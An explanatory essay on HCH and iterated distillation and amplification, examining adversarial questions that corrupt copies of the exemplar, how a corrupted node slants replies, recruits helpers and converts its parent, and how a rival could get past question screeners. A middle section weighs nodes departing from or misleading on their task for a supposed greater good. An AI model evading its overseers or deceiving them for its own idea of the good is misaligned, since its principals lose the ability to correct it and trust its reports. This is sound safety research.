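# Adversarial questions in HCH, and whether limiting communication between nodes stops them

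## How HCH and iterated amplification work

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised scheme for answering questions that are too hard for one person. Someone receives a question, breaks it into smaller ones and puts those to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post first published in January 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano presented the scheme as the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment", which is roughly what that person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

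People usually train a machine-learning system by showing it what to do or by judging what it did, but nobody can do either well for some tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. If many copies of a trustworthy person could handle such a task together, as in HCH, a system could learn from their joint answers. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a training procedure based on that hope. Its safety depends on how the copies behave, and some inputs, known as adversarial questions, might cause a copy to work against its task. One proposed defence is to limit how much each copy may read.

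### The definition

Christiano defines HCH using a man called Hugh, who can consult a question-answering machine whenever he likes. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, the machine contains another Hugh with a machine of his own, which contains another Hugh, and so on.

This is easiest to picture as a tree. Each copy of Hugh is a node, with a question, some time to work on it, and any answers that come back to it. The root is the top node, which receives the question from outside. An edge joins each node to every copy it consults. The exemplar is the real person whose way of answering questions every node imitates.

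The definition is circular, a problem discussed in the comments under the post. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, all his copies do too, and nobody ever answers it. Hugh can avoid this by answering whatever he can himself and asking the machine only questions smaller than the one he received, so that every chain of questions ends. Christiano conceded that without some such rule, many different sets of answers fit the definition equally well, and ruling out the bad ones takes extra work. Capping the number of levels also removes the ambiguity, because nodes at the bottom have nobody to ask. Their answers depend on the exemplar alone, and the answers at each higher level follow from those at the level below.

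### One question on its way through the tree

Suppose a city wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, worked out how one might divide this question, and part of their breakdown looks like this:

- Which design is better?
  - How useful is each design?
  - What does each design cost in total?
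    - What will construction cost?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - What are the non-financial costs, such as disruption?
  - What risks does each design carry?

The root reads the top question, decides that it is too big to answer in one sitting, and writes the three questions on the next level. The node that receives the cost question also finds it too big and splits it again. Two levels further down, a node has to find out what comparable projects cost. This question is small enough to answer directly, so the node looks up a few projects and writes a short reply.

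The answers then travel upwards. Suppose the reply is a range of prices per kilometre, and a neighbouring node reports that the second design needs a tunnel, which none of the comparable projects had. The node responsible for construction combines these and replies that the second design will probably cost a third more to build. The node above it considers that figure alongside maintenance and disruption, and tells the root that the second design is more expensive to build but cheaper to run. The root weighs this against the answers about usefulness and risk, and gives the city an answer.

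Christiano and colleagues point out that combining answers usually involves value judgments as well as facts. For example, a node may have to decide how much a shorter journey is worth, or how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years. The exemplar's values therefore enter wherever a node combines replies, both at the root and well below it.

### What crosses an edge

In the basic scheme, a parent node sends each child a question and gets back an answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied this kind of delegation, describes a node as having the question, a working area that lists the sub-questions asked so far with their answers, and eventually a reply. The node sends its parent only the reply, not its notes, false starts, sub-questions or the answers to them.

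So the root in the transit example sees only one line about cost, not the list of comparable projects. The node pricing construction doesn't know that a city is choosing between two designs unless its question includes this.

Existing systems show that information can get lost when a language model delegates work. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one model told a second to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website. The second model could not open the page because the site blocked bots, but it did not report this, and the first kept making requests that failed for the same reason. Context can also get lost when a model passes instructions down. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model split up tasks for crowd workers, including some that involved judging whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. For those, the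 model wrote sub-questions about the topic of the conversation and did not mention deception. The final answers to all of these deception tasks were wrong.

Neither system is HCH, and a careful person would probably write better sub-questions. But a node in HCH is limited in the same way, because it can use only what somebody thought to write down.

In some versions of HCH, a message can contain pointers to documents or other data, which the recipient can open or pass on unread. This lets nodes work on a book that none of them could read in one sitting. In a variant called strong HCH, a node can also send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted. Both features increase the information that can reach a node, so any limit on what nodes read has to count the data that pointers refer to as well as the visible text.

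Replies also carry mistakes upwards. Ought notes that one wrong response can spoil the overall answer if the people who use it are not careful enough, and being careful is harder than it sounds. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had an AI model divide questions into subtasks and fill in most of the answers for human raters to review. On questions that the model got wrong on its own, groups of three raters were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with the subtasks. The paper reports this as an observed difference between conditions and does not claim to have proven that the help caused it. The difference is what one would expect if people tend to accept an answer that is already on the page.

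### How big the tree gets

If every node asks ten sub-questions and there are six levels below the root, the number of nodes is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111.

Nine tenths of the nodes are on the bottom level. If each node works for fifteen minutes, as Ought assumes, the tree does about 278,000 hours of work on a single question, or about 140 years of full-time employment. The fifteen minutes can't include the time a node spends waiting for replies, because then the whole tree would have to finish within the root's fifteen minutes.

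People can only guess how much such a tree could achieve. A commenter asked Christiano about one with ten levels, ten queries per node and a day of thinking per node, which comes to 1.1 billion nodes and about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least with pointers, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

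The scheme depends on whether a large team of beginners can stand in for one expert, which is uncertain and probably varies with the subject. Someone who studies for a year develops expertise, but every node in the tree starts fresh and can receive what the others have learned only in writing. In the crowd-worker experiment, delegation helped when a task could be split into independent pieces and hurt when someone had to understand the whole.

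### From the tree to a trained model

HCH can't be run directly because it would need a huge number of copies of the same person. IDA is meant to get a similar result by growing the tree one level at a time and training a model at each stage.

1. The exemplar answers questions alone. Write f₀ for the resulting function from questions to answers, f₀: Q → A. Developers record many pairs of questions and answers, and train a model on them until it imitates f₀.
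2. The exemplar gets several copies of this model as assistants, and may now split a question, pass the pieces to the assistants and combine what comes back. This step is amplification. Write f₁ for the function that the person and the assistants compute together.
3. Developers train a new model to imitate f₁ directly. This step is distillation.
4. Copies of the new model replace the old assistants. The exemplar working with them computes f₂, and the cycle goes on.

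A person whose assistants imitate fₙ computes fₙ₊₁. If the imitation is perfect, f₁ is a tree with one level below the root, and f₆ with ten assistants per person is the tree of 1,111,111 nodes. HCH is the limit of fₙ as n goes to infinity.

Distillation reduces the work needed to answer each question. Computing f₆ with real people would take 1,111,111 sittings per question, but with a model that imitates f₅, it takes one person and ten calls to the model. Some quality is lost because the model is an imperfect copy. Chi Nguyen (2020) explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that a round is worth running only if amplification raises ability by more than distillation lowers it. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a strong model's performance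 by training a weaker one on its outputs.

Working in small steps is also meant to make training safer. The person with assistants should be more capable than the single model that learns from them, and so able to check it during training. This works only if several weaker copies, properly organised, can oversee something stronger than any one of them, which Nguyen lists as an assumption.

The finished model need not contain anything like a tree. Each round uses only one layer of splitting to produce training answers, and the model can learn any method of producing them. A rule about what may pass between nodes would therefore affect the answers the model learns from, but would not restrict its internal computation.

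Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, and they needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. The results show that the loop can be stable, but the experiments did not test whether people can split up real research questions, as Christiano and colleagues stress.

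Nobody could build a full HCH, because its tree is infinitely deep. Iterated amplification is the practical version, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes doubts that its algorithms would ever work very well. In any real attempt, the H would probably stand for a research group with software, internal rules and outside advisers, and such a group may be harder to mislead than one person alone.

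### Why anyone would trust the answers

The case for trusting HCH is that every node does what the exemplar would do with the same question and replies. If the exemplar is honest and careful and wants what we want, then each node splits questions and combines replies as an honest and careful person would, and the final answer should be the one this person would reach with vastly more time. The scheme also has no numerical target for the system to maximize regardless of the consequences, and each node makes a decent effort to answer its question and then stops.

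HCH might still behave differently from the exemplar at a desk. The nodes keep the exemplar's values but have far greater resources, and people with great resources sometimes do things they would never have considered without them. A node might also decide, for reasons the exemplar would endorse, that some other reply would do more good than a straight answer. Christiano also sees a tension here, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

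Supporters of IDA therefore want each node to be corrigible, which is a more modest goal than perfect agreement on values. A corrigible node cooperates with the person it serves by being honest, forthcoming and open to correction. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses the word broadly, for an agent that helps its user find and fix mistakes in the AI, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. He expects this property to survive amplification because it tends to repair itself. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants will still see that the user would want the error fixed, and will help fix it. Small errors should then shrink from one round to the next rather than accumulate.

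All of this assumes that every node keeps working in good faith. Christiano's argument covers gradual drift but excludes any change large enough to destroy corrigibility. A node that has stopped cooperating does not want to be corrected, and its parent sees only the reply it chooses to send.

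## What makes a question adversarial

David Udell calls an input an adversarial question if reading it causes a node to stop cooperating. Christiano writes about "attacks", a broader term, though most inputs that fit one description also fit the other.

### Two definitions

Udell calls a question adversarial for a given researcher if it would change his goals so much that he would stop answering in good faith. If reading a certain page would turn the exemplar against the project, it would do the same to any node that read it, and that node could then choose its replies to steer the nodes above it.

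Under this definition, whether a question is adversarial depends on who reads it, because the same argument can convert one person and bore another. Nobody can list the adversarial questions without saying whose copies will read them. A question also has to do more than change a node's goals. If a node pricing a tunnel reads an argument about animal farming and decides to give up meat, it will still price the tunnel honestly, so the argument doesn't count. The word "question" covers other inputs too, such as the output of a computer program that the node runs, which is one of Udell's examples. A reply from another node could have the same effect.

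Christiano considers an agent that talks to someone over a text channel. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes the agent to stop behaving cooperatively. Behaving cooperatively means being corrigible towards that person, which here includes following instructions. In his example, a clever argument convinces a copy of Christiano to sabotage the group's work.

The definitions can disagree when someone makes a threat. If a blackmailer threatens a node's family and the node slants its answer as a result, it has stopped cooperating, so the message is an attack. It is less clear whether the node's goals have changed, since the person wanted to protect the family all along. Udell counts threats as adversarial questions, so by "goals" he must mean what someone is currently trying to do as well as what they value most deeply. A commenter on his post thought he should distinguish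 the two. A person's values may stay fixed while their instrumental goals (what they pursue as a means to something else) change with their circumstances.

The two definitions also differ over a node that changes sides but waits to act on it. Such a node may answer the next hundred questions well while it waits for one that matters. Udell's definition already applies, because the node is no longer working in good faith. On Christiano's definition, one could say that the attack has not succeeded yet, because the node's behaviour is still cooperative.

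Five messages might each be harmless alone and still convert a node that reads them in order. Christiano's definition covers this case, but Udell's does so only if everything the node has read so far counts as a single input. The same commenter pointed out that this matters for short messages because the first one only has to get the reader to ask for more.

### The comparison with machine learning

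Udell takes the word "adversarial" from machine learning, where an adversarial example is an input that causes a trained model to make a mistake, often because somebody altered the input for that purpose. He imagines a model that looks for bone tumours in X-rays. All its training images came from one research hospital, whose machine gives them a slight background tint, and the model has learned to rely on some detail of the colour. At another hospital, where the tint is different, the model may label every image healthy. Anyone who knew this could also adjust the colours to get whatever diagnosis they wanted.

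The model fails because the new images come from a different probability distribution than its training images. Udell has a similar worry about HCH. People have only had time to think about a limited range of questions, and they mostly cope with those. A tree doing centuries of work on one problem will reach questions that nobody has considered. A person's good record on familiar questions is weaker evidence of how they would handle these new ones.

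The comparison with the X-ray model is limited because a converted node has a purpose of its own, and can use whatever intelligence it has to make its reply look right. The X-ray model does nothing more after mislabeling an image. A converted node may also answer most questions correctly, which a broken classifier would do only by luck.

A model trained by IDA could have both problems. If it imitates a person well, it also imitates the person's reaction to an adversarial question. Training may also introduce weaknesses that no human has, such as a sensitivity to odd punctuation. Christiano's proposals for making the group harder to attack are meant to remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, so developers would have to deal with the others separately.

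### Mistakes, lapses and shared weaknesses

Most wrong answers in a tree would not be caused by corruption. The node that estimates construction costs might overlook the tunnel and report a figure that is far too low, but it would want the error fixed. A corrupted node might report the same figure and want nobody to check it, and its parent couldn't tell the difference.

A node might also turn against the task for no particular reason. Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he would feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The tree of 1,111,111 nodes described earlier does roughly 34,700 eight-hour days of work on a single question, so at that rate about one question in 29 would have a lapsed node somewhere in its tree.

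Extra copies can help with this. Christiano calls the problem reliability amplification, meaning the combination of several agents that are probably corrigible into a group that is more so. In his simplest scheme, three copies discuss the problem and each proposes an answer. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approval. If each copy lapses with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three lapse is

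3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε².

ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for one fifteen-minute sitting. If every position in the tree had three copies and two sound copies could always outvote a lapsed one, a bad majority would occur somewhere in the tree for only about one question in 300 million.

That best case requires sound copies to recognise each other's answers as good, which may be difficult when a question has many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies who have picked different good answers can't agree on which proposals are good, voting will never get the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need to be about equally able. Two ordinary people who vote alongside a hostile superintelligence will probably end up doing what it wants.

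None of this helps when the cause is something that every copy reads. If a clever argument would convince Christiano to sabotage the project, it would also convince ten copies of him, and they would all vote for sabotage. Voting can even make things worse. If an argument converts a copy 90% of the time, it will convert a majority of three copies 97.2% of the time. If it converts a copy only 10% of the time, it will convert a majority 2.8% of the time. Three copies are therefore safer than one only if the argument fails more often than it succeeds. A commenter on Christiano's proposal also noticed this problem.

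*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formalizes the same distinction for a larger procedure that puts questions to people at the ends of a tree. It models each person as a function H: X → ΔY, which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the answers in Y. The procedure can correct for random noise by asking a question often enough. But if H is systematically wrong about the question, asking again only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

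Experiments with language models have found shared errors of this kind. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports tests on reward models, which score a text by how much human raters would probably like it. Developers use these scores to train language models, which may learn to produce texts that score well but aren't good. Combining several reward models reduced the problem, especially when the models differed from the start of their training rather than only in the last stage. But some faulty texts still scored well because every reward model in the group made similar errors. None of the reward models had been corrupted, so this is evidence only about voting.

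HCH is an extreme case, since all its nodes are the same person. Systems built from copies of one AI model would be similar. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems used for safety research may make more closely correlated errors than human researchers do, because they share weights, data and training processes.

Copies of the exemplar can share a weakness and still cooperate. If the exemplar has never learned that groundwater makes tunnels expensive, every copy will underestimate the cost, and a vote among them will produce the same underestimate, even though all of them are doing their best. An adversarial question exploits a shared weakness that affects cooperation itself. For example, it might contain a phrase that always provokes the exemplar, or an argument they find far more convincing than they should.

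Christiano treats security as a separate problem from reliability. Reliability is about how often an agent fails by chance, while security is about how hard it is to find an input on which the agent will fail badly. An agent can be very reliable without being secure. For example, someone who lapses on one day in a billion might still fail every time they read a particular sentence. Security amplification is Christiano's name for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The group has to change what each member reads or how the members work together, because adding copies that do the same thing does not make it harder to attack.

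### Three kinds of adversarial question

Udell discusses political ideologies, threats that a careful person would take seriously, and texts unlike anything people have considered. The evidence for them varies widely.

**Ideological arguments.** People have given up their old goals after reading or hearing a political argument. Followers of the last century's big ideologies had to do a lot for them, including spreading the ideas and opposing competing ones. A node studying why earlier transit schemes failed might read a convincing political tract, even a false one, and conclude that the city government is illegitimate. It could then decide that the most useful thing it can do is make sure the project collapses.

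Udell doubts that ideology would be an intractable problem, because developers choose the exemplar. They can pick someone who is hard to win over to a cause, warn that person about attempts to change their values, and train only on answers the person gives in a serious working mood. Udell also expects conversion to take a fair amount of text. Several manifestos have converted many people, but making the case for a worldview in a 280-character tweet is much harder, although he does not rule out that a tweet could do it.

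Historical examples support the claim that some texts convert some people, but they don't show how a carefully chosen and forewarned person would react. Intelligent people have joined terrible movements, however, and Udell does not seem to rely entirely on careful selection. In the comments, he wrote that people reason hopelessly badly about politics and that HCH should stick to the kinds of research people are good at.

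**Credible threats** worry Udell more, because being level-headed may not help against them. He imagines a researcher at one node who uses an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check formal models of the world for bad consequences. The program returns a proof that, roughly, unless the researcher acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him, each with his whole life up to this moment, and torture those that refuse. The researcher can't rule out that he is one of the copies. He checks the proof and finds no mistake. Unless he is extraordinarily brave, he will comply and send his parent node whatever reply the proof specified.

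Udell calls such threats decision-theoretic, after the theory of rational choice, because they change what it is rational for the victim to do. Good reasoning offers some protection against a bad political argument, but with these threats it would only help the victim see sooner that the threat is real.

A valid proof is not enough to make the threat credible, though. A theorem prover shows only what follows from its premises, and these would have to describe the actual world well enough to establish that someone is able and willing to carry out the torture. The researcher could reasonably doubt the premises rather than believe the conclusion. Udell says the researcher would check the assumptions too, and acknowledges that nobody has yet come across a convincing argument of this sort. The threat therefore remains hypothetical, but one can see how it would work if the premises held.

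**Texts outside human experience.** The first two kinds work through ideas that a person can understand. Udell also considers strings of characters that might change someone's goals without making any sense to them. He compares them to flashing lights that set off epileptic seizures. The lights contain no argument, and understanding how they work doesn't prevent the seizure.

A node that was simply pricing a tunnel would be very unlikely to write or receive such a text. It might find one if it ran a program that searched through enormous numbers of strings, or through arbitrary computations, and then read the highest-scoring result. No such text is known. A seizure is also a much cruder effect than a lasting change of goals that leaves someone able to write plausible replies, so the comparison makes the idea imaginable but gives little reason to believe it.

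### The argument that such inputs exist

Udell nevertheless thinks it likely that some short texts would turn a person against their task. His reasoning doesn't depend on any particular example, and goes roughly like this:

1. The design of HCH determines which texts a node could receive. If messages can have up to 280 characters, every string of that length is a possible input.
2. Human brains are a product of natural selection, and nobody designed them to be provably secure against harmful inputs.
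3. People have considered only a tiny part of the set of possible texts.
4. It would be remarkable if that part already contained all the texts with the strongest effects on people.
5. The claim is only that adversarial inputs exist, so a single one is enough to make it true.

We can roughly estimate the numbers behind the third premise. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸⁰ strings of 280 characters, or about 10⁴⁰¹. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so suppose that a writer of sensible English has only about one free yes-or-no choice per character. That leaves 2²⁸⁰ texts, or about 10⁸⁴. If a hundred billion people had each read a billion different ones, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, they would have covered 10²⁰ texts, or about one in 10⁶⁴.

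The second premise is true but weaker than it may look, because a system can be secure without a proof that it is. Christiano adds some support from computer security, where complicated systems usually turn out to have many vulnerabilities, both in the machines and in the people who use them. A brain is certainly complicated, but that doesn't settle whether a short text could exploit one of its vulnerabilities to change a person's goals, rather than confuse or bore them.

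The fourth premise is likely to be the most disputed. Preachers, politicians and advertisers have been looking for words that move people for thousands of years, and the rest of us repeat the ones that work. So the texts we have seen should include a much higher proportion of persuasive ones than a random sample would, and the undiscovered ones may not be much stronger. This objection is weaker for meaningless strings, because hardly anyone has searched among them.

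Even so, the conclusion is modest and seems plausible for messages of this length. It becomes less certain as the permitted messages get shorter, because there are fewer possible texts and so less chance that one of them is harmful. The text also has to corrupt the particular exemplar, since one that would corrupt only somebody else is no danger.

The argument doesn't establish how often a node would meet such an input. A tree of 1,111,111 nodes passes about 2.2 million messages between its nodes for each question it answers. If one message in a hundred million were adversarial, about one question in 45 would involve one. If the rate were one in 10²⁰, it would be about one question in 45 trillion, which is too rare to worry about.

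Nodes receive questions that other nodes wrote for a reason and the results of searches that favour some outputs over others, rather than random strings, so counting harmful texts wouldn't settle the matter either. Christiano therefore thinks it more meaningful to ask how hard it is to find a bad input than what share of inputs are bad. If finding one is hard enough, nobody will encounter one in practice. Udell thinks a system with enough computing power might plausibly come across even very rare ones.

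### Leaving the task for good reasons

A commenter on Udell's post described a case that doesn't fit neatly under either definition. Someone asks HCH for the capital of France. The human it models knows that the output "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. A decent person would write "42", so HCH does too, and it fails at its task because it shares our values.

Nothing adversarial has happened by Udell's definition, because the node's goals haven't changed. By Christiano's definition, the answer depends on what counts as cooperation, because the node didn't follow the instruction or explain itself but did what the person asking would surely have wanted. No message turned the node against anyone, and it only knew something important, so it is also hard to point to an attack.

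The commenter also gave a more realistic version. Suppose an accurate answer to our question would do some good, but HCH can think of another question whose answer would do a thousand times as much. If HCH is really trying to do what is best for us, it would seem to have little reason to answer the question we asked.

Much the same dispute came up in a discussion transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Joe Collman, an audience member, asked what HCH would do with the question "Do you like bananas?" A person alone at a desk would just answer it. Collman thought that a tree with vast resources would instead send back information that could save lives, because a caring person with those resources would do so. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that this would be the wrong person to put in the tree. He said the person should be somebody who tries to do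 what the user wants, and that the system has failed if its reply annoys the user.

AI alignment theorist Scott Garrabrant argued that most nodes would see cooperation as the best way to help the world. A node that receives a small chemistry problem and works on something else only adds noise. Donald Hobson added that if the top question is important, other nodes are already dealing with the larger issues, so a node at the bottom can do the most good by solving its chemistry problem.

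This seems right for nodes deep in the tree, as long as they trust the others to do their part. It is less convincing for the root, which replies directly to the outside world and is where both "42" and the banana question arise. Collman also expected that almost anyone would come to judge actions by their consequences after enough reflection. If so, choosing a cooperative exemplar would not guarantee cooperation, because the exemplar's enlightened judgment might be less cooperative than the exemplar. Shah and Garrabrant did not accept that developers should choose a person who reasons this way.

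So not every departure from the task is corruption in the ordinary sense. A node that replies "I won't answer this, because I think you should look at something more urgent" has left the task, but it has told the user why and left the decision to them, which is compatible with corrigibility. The "42" case is so awkward partly because any explanation would be a different output and would doom the world. In most realistic cases the node could explain itself. Misleading its parent instead would be a problem even if the node meant well, because the parent can't tell a well-meant deception from a hostile one. The commenter made a related point, that if a well-meaning system may sometimes manipulate us for our own good, we can no longer treat manipulation as proof that something has gone wrong.

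Udell replied that HCH doesn't have to be so ambitious. As he understood it, HCH is meant to provide a first generation of AI research assistants to help people design better systems later. A meek assistant that works on whatever it receives, even badly chosen questions, would be enough for this. People would have to be careful about what they asked, but they could use its help to build a system that handles poor requests more wisely.

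The commenter agreed that such an assistant would be fine but doubted that IDA would produce one. The case for trusting IDA is that the model imitates a good person. If a good person would sometimes abandon the task, a meek assistant has to differ from that person in exactly those situations, so its safety no longer follows from the original argument. Checking that every output sticks to the task wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't change the node's motives. A node that badly wanted to get "42" across would look for a way to do so within the rules.

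One solution, suggested by Shah, is to find an exemplar who sincerely wants to act as an assistant, so that imitation and meekness require the same behaviour. An argument for secretly pursuing some greater good would then be an adversarial question for copies of that person. It would not change copies of someone who already thought that way, who would be dangerous before receiving any message.

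## How corruption enters the tree and spreads

Even an exemplar who sincerely wants to be an assistant may have a weakness that some message could exploit. The message might arrive with the question people ask the root. A node might also come across it while reading, or run a program that produces it. The damage depends on what the affected node can do and how the nodes around it react.

### Three ways in

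Somebody outside the tree could write a question meant to corrupt the root, which reads all of it. Developers can guard against this by having people read the questions first. A commenter on Udell's post described how a rival AI could get past these readers by searching for a message that looks innocent but causes some node deep inside the tree to write the harmful question itself. For example, the city's transit question might come with budget documents whose figures contain an odd pattern. A node five levels down would try to explain the pattern and, in doing so, follow the line of thought the attacker had planned. The people screening the question would never see the harmful text, because it wouldn't exist until the tree started working on the question. Avoiding risky searches wouldn't protect the nodes either, since the rival would already have done the searching.

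Udell replied that he had been picturing a world in which AI-assisted adversaries don't yet have access to HCH. He wanted HCH to withstand only the hazards it might encounter, and could avoid, in its own research. This makes his claim much narrower, and it is hard to keep adversaries from having access, because anyone who writes a document that a node later reads has some access to the tree. In the thought experiment Udell uses to introduce HCH, each copy works in a room with a library and a powerful computer but no internet connection. That would keep most outsiders away, but someone would still have to choose the books, and a real system without internet access would be less useful.

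The same commenter asked about threats and offers that rivals make openly. Udell had suggested that HCH might refuse decision-theoretic questions, and the commenter wondered whether people would then have to face them without its help. Udell said this worried him, because people may need a good deal of decision theory to finish making AI safe. He could only hope that nodes would manage the useful parts while avoiding the most dangerous ones, and he called his answer inadequate.

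A node can also come across harmful text without an adversary. How often this happens depends on the subject. A node studying the history of political movements will encounter persuasive ideology far more often than one looking up the price of concrete. In Udell's picture, lines of inquiry tend to lead towards harmful inputs, and the precautions that developers build into the tree counteract this tendency. As he understands Christiano, the precautions should outweigh it even as the tree grows, because people design them to counter harmful inputs, which turn up by accident.

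This is less reassuring when a node runs a program, since the program's output may not be due to chance. Udell compares someone who picks library books at random with someone whose books are chosen by a person trying to convert them. After the same number of books, the second reader is much more likely to change their mind. A search program can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a node asks for the transit proposal that planners would find most convincing, and the program tries billions of texts and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. That text may rate highly because of persuasive tricks rather than good planning. Udell also fears that an unrestricted search over computations could find a program with goals of its own, which would then work against the node that ran it.

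Christiano describes a further case in which no node reads anything harmful. One node asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. A tree that acts on the second answer is pursuing its own interpretation of the user's values, and no longer has a reason to accept correction. Christiano doesn't think good sense is enough for a person to avoid this. The person also has to know which kinds of optimization lead to trouble, and Christiano says researchers still need to work this out.

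### What a corrupted node can do

Suppose the node responsible for construction costs in the transit example has turned against the project. Its helpers have replied honestly, and it is about to write to its parent.

The corrupted node's easiest option is to slant its answer. It could add a third to the price of the second design and give a plausible reason, and the parent would see only that reply. Its main difficulty may be knowing which way to slant the answer, because it can't tell from a bare question about construction costs which false figure would do the most damage.

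A corrupted node can also send questions downwards. The helpers it calls are fresh copies of the exemplar who have not read whatever corrupted their parent, and it may be able to use them without corrupting them. If it asks which considerations would most change a careful planner's mind about public transit, they will sincerely try to find out. How much help it gets depends on its position in the tree. In a tree of 1,111,111 nodes, a node directly below the root heads a branch of 111,111 nodes, which can do about 28,000 hours of work, or 14 years of full-time employment. A node on the bottom level has no helpers and only fifteen minutes to work.

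If the corrupted node's helpers would object to what it wants, it can send them the harmful text and try to corrupt them too. An honest helper that recognises the danger can refuse, but in the basic scheme it replies only to its parent and can't warn anyone else. So once the node at the top of a branch is corrupt, it controls everything that leaves the branch, even if all the nodes below it are honest.

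The corrupted node's most ambitious option is to convert its parent by writing a reply that contains the harmful argument or makes the parent curious enough to ask for more. A parent that asked for a construction price would probably be suspicious of an unrelated argument, so the argument has to look like part of an answer about construction. If the parent is converted, it has the same options one level higher, with about ten times as many helpers.

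In pure HCH, the corruption ends when the tree returns its answer. In IDA, it can persist because developers train the next model on answers from the current round. If a corrupted node has influenced some of these answers, the new model learns to give similar ones.

### How likely corruption is to reach the root

Nobody has measured how often a node would become corrupt or how often it could convert its parent, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose each node has a chance p of one in a million of becoming corrupt through something it meets in its own work. With N = 1,111,111 nodes, the chance that this happens at least once is

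1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. So two questions in three would have a corrupted node somewhere in the tree. It would usually be at the bottom, where nine tenths of the nodes are.

From there, the corruption has to convert six nodes in a row to reach the root. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, all six succeed with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each succeeds with probability 0.5, this falls to 1.6%. Long paths therefore protect the root well only when conversion is hard.

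But a tree has many paths, and some corruption starts closer to the root. The last column of the table accounts for both, assuming that every node has the same one-in-a-million chance of starting out corrupted and that all conversion attempts are independent.

| Chance of converting each parent | Chance of six conversions in a row | Chance that the root becomes corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 45% |
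| 50% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 0.0007% |

The big drop between the last two rows comes from the shape of the tree. Each level has ten times as many nodes as the one above it, and so ten times as many places where corruption can start. If s is the chance of converting a parent, the expected number of chains of conversion that reach the root is

p × (1 + 10s + (10s)² + … + (10s)⁶).

With ten helpers per node, each extra level adds more danger than the level before it if s is above 10%. Below that, each level adds less, and the total stays close to p however deep the tree gets. Making the tree deeper is therefore fairly safe only if more than nine in ten attempts to convert a parent fail.

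Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, because copies of one person share their weaknesses. Suppose that half of all harmful arguments convert every copy and the other half convert none. The average success rate per step is still 50%, but half of the arguments that start at the bottom would reach the root, rather than 1.6%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the copies are working on different questions, and an argument about tunnels may not convert a node that is thinking about bus fares.

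A false answer can also do harm without corrupting the nodes that read it. If a corrupted node reports that tunnels cost twice as much as they do, the honest nodes above it will use that figure in their own estimates, and the root may recommend the wrong design. The answer can be a single number and doesn't need to be persuasive. Its effect tends to shrink as it moves up the tree, because each parent combines it with other replies, and a node at the bottom answers only a very small question. But some decisions depend on one small fact, and nodes near the root answer much more important questions.

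### Spread without an attacker

In the cases so far, one node meets something harmful and deliberately passes it on. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, thinks a more likely problem is that people who repeatedly pass messages to copies of themselves will drift into habits nobody intended. In the version of HCH he considers, each copy works for about two weeks before it answers.

Steiner borrows the term "attractor" from dynamical systems, where it means the states that a process tends to settle into. For HCH, he defines an attractor as a set of messages, small compared with all possible messages, such that a person who receives one of them writes another from the same set. One of his examples is very sad text, if reading it reliably makes the exemplar write more of it. An attractor can also be good, as when well-reasoned answers might encourage the next copy to reason well.

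In an attractor, some property of the messages a node reads turns up again in the message it writes, though the messages can otherwise differ. Attractors also recover from small deviations. If a message is a little less gloomy than the ones before it, a reader who tends towards gloom will make the next one gloomier again.

This makes a carefully constructed brainwashing text a poor candidate, because it might work only if every character is right, and so fail once a node paraphrases it. An ordinary human tendency can survive paraphrase, missing context and a change of subject, so Steiner expects the strongest attractors to look like familiar human nature, "just turned up to 11". They might include an exaggerated respect for one's own earlier conclusions, or a taste for ideas that feel deep.

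A node writes its first sub-question before it receives any replies, so that sub-question depends only on the question the node was given. The next node's first sub-question depends only on that one, and so on down the tree. This is the same function applied repeatedly, which is the usual setting for attractors. Some of the resulting patterns would never end. For example, a node with a question about malaria vaccines might ask about malaria drugs, and the next node might ask about vaccines again. HCH needs a rule to prevent such loops, but the rule doesn't remove all the attractors. The questions in a gloomy chain can get shorter until a node asks nothing, and still make every node along the way gloomy.

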